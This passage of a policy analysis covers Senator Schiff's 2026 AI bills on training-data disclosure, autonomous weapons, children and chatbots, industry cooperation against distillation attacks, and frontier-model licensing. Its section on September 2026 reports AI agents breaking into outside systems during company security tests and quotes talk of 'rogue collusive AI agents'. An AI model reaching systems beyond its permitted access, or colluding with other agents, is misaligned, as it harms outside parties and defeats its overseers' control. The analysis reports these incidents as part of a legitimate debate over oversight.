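The limit to registered works is probably the most important change. Copyright protects a work as soon as someone writes or records it, so the 2024 bill would have covered nearly every recent blog post and photograph on the web. The CLEAR Act leaves out creators who never register, including many amateurs. But most American creators already have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) predicts that the bill would encourage more of them to register.

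The CLEAR Act also fixes a deadline problem for companies with existing models. The 2024 bill would have required them to file within 30 days of the act taking effect, though the Register had 180 days to write the filing rules. The new bill has them wait for the rules, but it doesn't solve the problem for a company that releases a new model during those 180 days.

Suppose the law and the Register's rules are already in force, and a company has scraped 100,000 copyrighted books and 50,000 copyrighted songs. The owners have registered 90,000 of these works. The company's staff will start using the finished model on paid projects on May 1, and the public can buy access from July 1.

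Under the 2024 bill, the company would have to file a summary of all 150,000 works by June 1 or owe a penalty of at least $5,000. The bill didn't specify who would impose the penalty or whether it would apply per work or per dataset. If the company had instead bought the dataset and used it unchanged, the dataset's maker would have had to file.

Under the CLEAR Act, the company itself would have to file a notice by April 1, because the staff's paid projects count as commercial use. The notice would have to cover only the 90,000 registered works. If it left out 1,000 registered books, their owners could sue. The bill's wording allows a judge to count each omitted book as a separate failure or the defective notice as a single failure. Under the first reading, penalties could start at $5 million, which the yearly cap would reduce to $2.5 million. Under the second, they could start at $5,000.

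Even the maximum penalty is small for a leading AI company. A court order to stop using an undisclosed book could hurt more, because engineers can't easily remove one book from a trained model and the company might have to withdraw the model for a time. But the company could end the order by filing the missing notice, so it would have a good reason to file, even late, and little reason to stop using the book.

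### Who supports disclosure

Schiff's office listed 34 organizations that endorsed the CLEAR Act, several of which had also backed the 2024 bill. The list includes the main unions for actors (SAG-AFTRA), screenwriters, directors and musicians, and the Authors Guild. It also includes the Recording Industry Association of America, the National Music Publishers' Association, and the music licensing bodies ASCAP, BMI and SESAC.

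Most of the supporters quoted in *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) want disclosure as a step toward getting paid. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild said authors could find out when a company had used their work "and demand a license". Russell Hollander of the Directors Guild said the union needed to know whose work was in the training data before it could address its members' concerns about consent and pay. IATSE, the stage and film crews' union whose president had campaigned for Schiff in 2000, argued that unlicensed use threatened its members' health care, pensions and future jobs.

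A few supporters had other reasons. An association of scientific publishers wanted AI tools that researchers could audit. Bria, an AI company that trains only on licensed material, welcomed a disclosure requirement that would mainly burden its competitors. The Songwriters Guild of America supported the bill only "in principle" and hoped Congress would pass "the best version".

The big film studios did not join them. PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026) noted the absence of the Motion Picture Association, whose members disagreed about how hard to push for legislation. The alliance that bargains for film and television producers was also absent, and was about to negotiate with the actors' and writers' unions over AI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a lobby group for copyright owners, thanked Schiff and Curtis but spoke only of working with them toward "appropriately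 crafted" legislation.

### The arguments over disclosure

AI developers have resisted disclosure because of the cost of identifying tens of millions of works, and because they fear that lists would attract lawsuits. The cost is a serious objection, since scraped files often lack a title or an author and the same book can appear in many copies and fragments. The CLEAR Act reduces the task by covering only works in an official register. The difficulty of complying would depend largely on what the Register of Copyrights accepted as "sufficiently detailed". A list of titles might be manageable for a company that had kept good records, and Snell & Wilmer advised developers to start logging all their training material. The makers of older models may no longer be able to reconstruct what they used, and the bill makes no exception for them.

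The fear of lawsuits is a weaker argument against disclosure, since it is partly a wish to keep copyright owners from learning that their work was used. Still, the lists could lead to expensive cases against companies that had done nothing illegal. The Copyright Alliance argues that good records would help both sides settle questions of infringement.

Developers also regard their choice of training data as a trade secret. The AI company xAI made that argument when it sued in December 2025 to block California's Training Data Transparency Act. That law requires developers to publish general summaries of their datasets, and PYMNTS found the early summaries short on detail. The CLEAR Act would make developers disclose much more, in a public database and with no exemption for trade secrets. Rivals could learn which collections a company had found worth using, though not how it had filtered or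 weighted the works.

One compromise is the TRAIN Act, which Schiff introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Peter Welch and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. It would let copyright owners check a developer's training records for their own work. This would protect more of the developer's secrets, but each owner would have to pursue each developer separately.

The dispute over fair use is more fundamental. Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes, depending on factors such as how much they transform it and whether they harm its market. The Copyright Office expects some AI training to qualify and some not to. In 2025 federal judges ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books, while another judge ruled against a company that had used another company's legal material to build a competing research tool. The Trump administration believes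 that training on copyrighted work is lawful. In March 2026 it asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, and in September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, Giella reports.

Developers can ask why they should have to report training if it is fair use. Snell & Wilmer points out that a company could be liable under the CLEAR Act for failing to file even if it had infringed nothing. The best reply is that fair use depends on the facts, and copyright owners can't test a company's defense without knowing what it copied and how. The Anthropic case supports this reply, because the judge accepted the training as fair use but not the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The bill leaves the fair use question open, so it is also compatible with the administration's wish to let the courts decide.

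Some creators make the opposite complaint, that disclosure without a duty to license does too little. Schiff said his bill would help in "making sure creators are fairly compensated", but nothing in it would pay them. Penalties would go to the Copyright Office, and a copyright owner who won a case would recover only legal costs. The Music Artist Coalition said it would keep fighting for consent and compensation, and Songwriters of North America called the bill "a necessary first step". In July 2025 Trump rejected a general duty to pay, saying it was "not doable" for an AI company to pay for every article and book, according to TheWrap's *Adam Schiff's Proposed Bill Would Require Tech Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works*. His argument applies much more to compulsory licensing than to disclosure.

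How much creators would gain from the CLEAR Act depends mainly on the courts. Public lists would show copyright owners which companies to bill if judges require licenses for most training, but a company could list every book it had used without owing the authors anything if judges find that most training is fair use.

### The CLEAR Act in Congress

The CLEAR Act has made no visible progress since Schiff introduced it. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, on which he sits. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, Curtis was still its only cosponsor at the end of August 2026, and the Senate had held no roll-call vote on it. In June the same committee approved the NO FAKES Act, another bill popular with performers, which targets unauthorized AI replicas of people, as PYMNTS reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). In late November Giella surveyed the copyright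 bills before Congress and discussed the TRAIN Act at length but did not mention the CLEAR Act. Unless the CLEAR Act passes by early January 2027, Schiff will have to introduce it a third time. He and Curtis worked together on other AI bills in 2026.

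## Senate bills on weapons, chatbots and frontier AI, 2026

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI companies give the government unrestricted access to their technology. Anthropic, whose AI tools the military used in its war on Iran, refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to develop weapons that fire without human involvement. In March the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers the government regards as a security threat. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government had violated its constitutional rights.

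Schiff took Anthropic's side. He told The Verge he was "alarmed to see the Pentagon take aim at Anthropic" over policies that he said most Americans agreed with, according to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails*. On March 12 he promised a bill in the "coming weeks", The Hill reported in *Schiff steps into AI guardrail fight* (2026). Some Republicans also disliked the administration's conduct, including Senator Thom Tillis, who called it "sophomoric", according to an Axios report that Schiff's office reposted as *Sen. Schiff “drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying”* (2026).

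A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Schiff proposed that Congress write the limits into law, which would take the decision away from both the company and the Pentagon.

### The HALO Act

Schiff took almost three months to introduce the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act. He did so on June 8, 2026, and announced no cosponsors. The bill covers weapons that use AI to operate with full or partial autonomy, and some uses of AI for surveillance.

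If the Pentagon wanted a drone that uses AI to choose targets, it would have to review the system before developing and fielding it, keep testing it, and update the review after any material change to the AI. A designated commander would have the final say over the drone's use of force. The Pentagon would also have to keep detailed records of how the drone selected its targets so that investigators could examine a strike.

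The bill would forbid the Pentagon from removing humans from decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It would also ban using AI to monitor people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, such as the right to protest. Schiff took these bans and the bill's whistleblower protections from an existing national security memorandum on AI, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). Putting them in law would prevent a president from withdrawing them without Congress.

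In some ways the HALO Act is weaker than the terms Anthropic had insisted on. It regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, and a commander might comply by choosing the area and type of target in advance, without approving each shot. The word "solely" would also let the Pentagon monitor a protester if it had a second reason.

Schiff timed the bill for the defense act, which Congress has to pass every year and which often includes smaller bills. UPI reported in *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* (2026) that Senator Elissa Slotkin, another Democrat, was preparing a separate bill on AI in defense.

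### Children and chatbots

In April, Schiff joined Republican Senator Mike Rounds on the LIFT AI Act, which would fund teaching about AI in schools and which the American Federation of Teachers supported (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026). On June 23, he and Republican Senator John Curtis, his partner on the CLEAR Act, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in response to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. The bill would require chatbot companies to build in design guardrails and parental settings (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).

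Several other bills already covered this subject. Two in the Senate, the CHAT Act and the GUARD Act, would require chatbots to verify users' ages. On June 29 the House passed a larger package on children's online safety that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not talking to a human, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In September California Governor Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have parental controls, crisis protocols and outside child safety audits.

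### Letting AI companies cooperate

On July 23 Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, or CATS Act. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House, with five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors.

Schiff presented the bill mainly as a defense against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities without permission by training another model on its answers. A foreign lab might do this by sending an American model millions of questions, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Schiff warned that China or another adversary could steal American advances in AI and "weaponize" them against the United States.

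A company that detects such an attack might want to warn its rivals. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies are unsure how much cooperation it allows. The CATS Act would create an exemption for two activities:

- Companies could share information about an AI security risk in good faith, if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce it.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if their only purpose was to reduce security risks and they gave written notice first.

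The companies could do this through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum or government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Price fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. The attorney general could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. The sponsors modeled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which has let companies share information about hacking for a decade, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Schiff's office.

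The second exemption goes well beyond distillation. The Software & Information Industry Association, which supported the bill, said the exemption would cover cooperation on chemical, biological and nuclear risks and on loss of control over AI. This may explain why the bill had such varied supporters, including Google, the conservative America First Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger of advanced AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that companies able to cooperate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

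Companies could use safety as a pretext to hold back competing products. The bill limits this risk but doesn't remove it, because a company's "exclusive purpose" is hard for outsiders to prove or disprove.

### "Asleep at the wheel"

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic then disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real computer systems belonging to outsiders during a security test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same.

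On September 13, Schiff responded to that week's news in a newsletter post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and said that researchers were already losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He wrote that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years, though he described himself as "far from an expert". His earlier AI bills had concerned particular harms, such as deceptive advertisements and unpaid creators, but in this post he treated the technology itself as a danger to society.

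Schiff argued that new laws were needed because Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves and had failed on both social media and foreign interference online. His own 2019 letters to the platforms about deepfakes fit that account, since they led to no new legal duties for the companies. The comparison with social media is limited, because the platforms mostly resisted regulation, while Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring" for it.

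Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Amodei and Altman had just offered to admit them voluntarily, and Schiff wanted a law requiring every company to do so. He also wanted companies to "properly and safely pace new developments", but he warned that regulation should not entrench monopolies, override important state laws or cede ground to China.

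These aims partly conflict, because outside monitors and slower development take time and money. The largest companies can spare both more easily than small ones, and Chinese companies would not have to follow American rules. The post didn't cover how to balance these aims.

Later that month four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The CATS Act was meant to reduce this kind of legal risk, but it would probably have given only partial protection. It would allow agreements to delay or limit a model's release, while Amodei had called for slower improvement of the models themselves.

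### Congress and the White House in the fall

Senators were also negotiating a bill that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. Schiff had warned against doing so the day before. By September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Republicans also blocked attempts to pass AI safety bills quickly, including one by Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

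The White House preferred an agreement with the industry. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Schiff had already written in his post that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it".

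In November he also urged Congress to refuse any bailout of AI companies, according to *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Charles, 2026).

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package". The press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said the act would bring oversight to the most advanced and dangerous AI development.

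The act would create a licensing regime, in which a company may not release a model until a regulator approves it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced models. Independent verification organizations, private bodies outside the AI companies, would do the testing, and the government would then approve or block the model. A refusal could cost a developer far more than an ordinary fine, because the company would already have paid to train the model.

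The number of companies affected would depend on which models counted as advanced. Legislators often define this by the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, including those used in any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently.

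### Three proposals compared

When Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, there were two rival proposals in the House. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy had written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, two weeks after Jacobs's office published an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

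| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Needs approval in advance | Needs no license, but the government can block it | Must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Testing | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
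| Growth in capabilities | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator can require limits |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI draft the strongest of the three, and they are right on most points. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. CAISI could require a company to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans meaningfully involved. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Trahan published a separate bill on liability in October.

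The House's SAFE AI draft is also closer than the MONITOR Act to Schiff's September post. He asked for monitors inside the companies and a safe pace of development, and the draft provides for both more directly. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The exception is emergency orders to halt a model, which the commerce secretary could issue almost at once.

All three proposals avoid preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. This was a big change from July, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act as a single national standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, said it would prevent a "fifty-state patchwork" (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Many other Democrats considered preemption unacceptable (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*),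 and Obernolte has not joined the revised bill.

Preserving state laws matters particularly to California, Schiff's state. In September it created a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, which a federal law preempting state rules might have overridden. But preemption was the main thing Democrats could offer Republicans and the industry in exchange for stricter rules. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, said in October that there would be no compromise without it. Not all Republicans support preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter" during the debate over an earlier House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

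### The arguments over licensing

The best argument for Schiff's licensing regime is that the government already decides which models companies may release, without clear rules. A licensing law could at least specify what companies have to prove. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalized government approval of new models. In June, the Commerce Department also put export controls on two Anthropic models. Members of both parties asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

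Commercial pressure is another reason for an outside check. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models and withheld a new one over safety concerns, but a voluntary system depends on every company being willing to do that.

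Mandatory review has had Republican support before. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Another bipartisan group of senators had proposed a new federal office to do similar work, as MacKenzie reported in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

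The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power to refuse a license. Schiff was alarmed when the administration punished Anthropic for its limits on military use. The MONITOR Act would give the executive branch a say over every advanced model, which an administration could use to reward friendly companies and delay others. Published standards and a right to challenge refusals in court would reduce this danger. The current informal system has few such protections, so the objection applies to it at least as strongly.

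There is also doubt about whether anyone knows how to test these models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the first House draft, argues for private verifiers over government testing "because the tests don't exist yet". The hope is that competing verifiers will invent better tests. But a regulator that must approve or reject a model needs reliable tests immediately. With poor ones, it might block safe models or approve dangerous ones.

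Private verifiers may also have the wrong incentives. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* argues that competition will reward good work because AI developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer in a hurry may care more about speed and price than rigor. To address this, the July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Department withdraw the licenses of biased or careless verifiers. It would also have required a congressional watchdog to report annually on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

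The regulator would need a large expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the July bill would have given a new Commerce Department office, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. A licensing regime would add a decision on every covered model. If the office fell behind, its delays would slow American companies whether or not their models were dangerous, which would make Schiff's concern about China more pressing.

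Approval before release might also come too late. In the incidents that companies disclosed in September, AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, while the companies were still testing them, so a release license alone would not have prevented this. Government evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI draft, would have a better chance of noticing the problem early.

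### Prospects

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with no Republican cosponsor about a month before the end of the Congress. Like his other pending bills, it will almost certainly lapse in early January 2027 unless he reintroduces it in the new Congress.

Democrats will control Congress from January. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October for "constant oversight" of frontier AI by the government and independent experts. That should help a new version of the bill get a hearing. It would still need Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of Trump, who promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.
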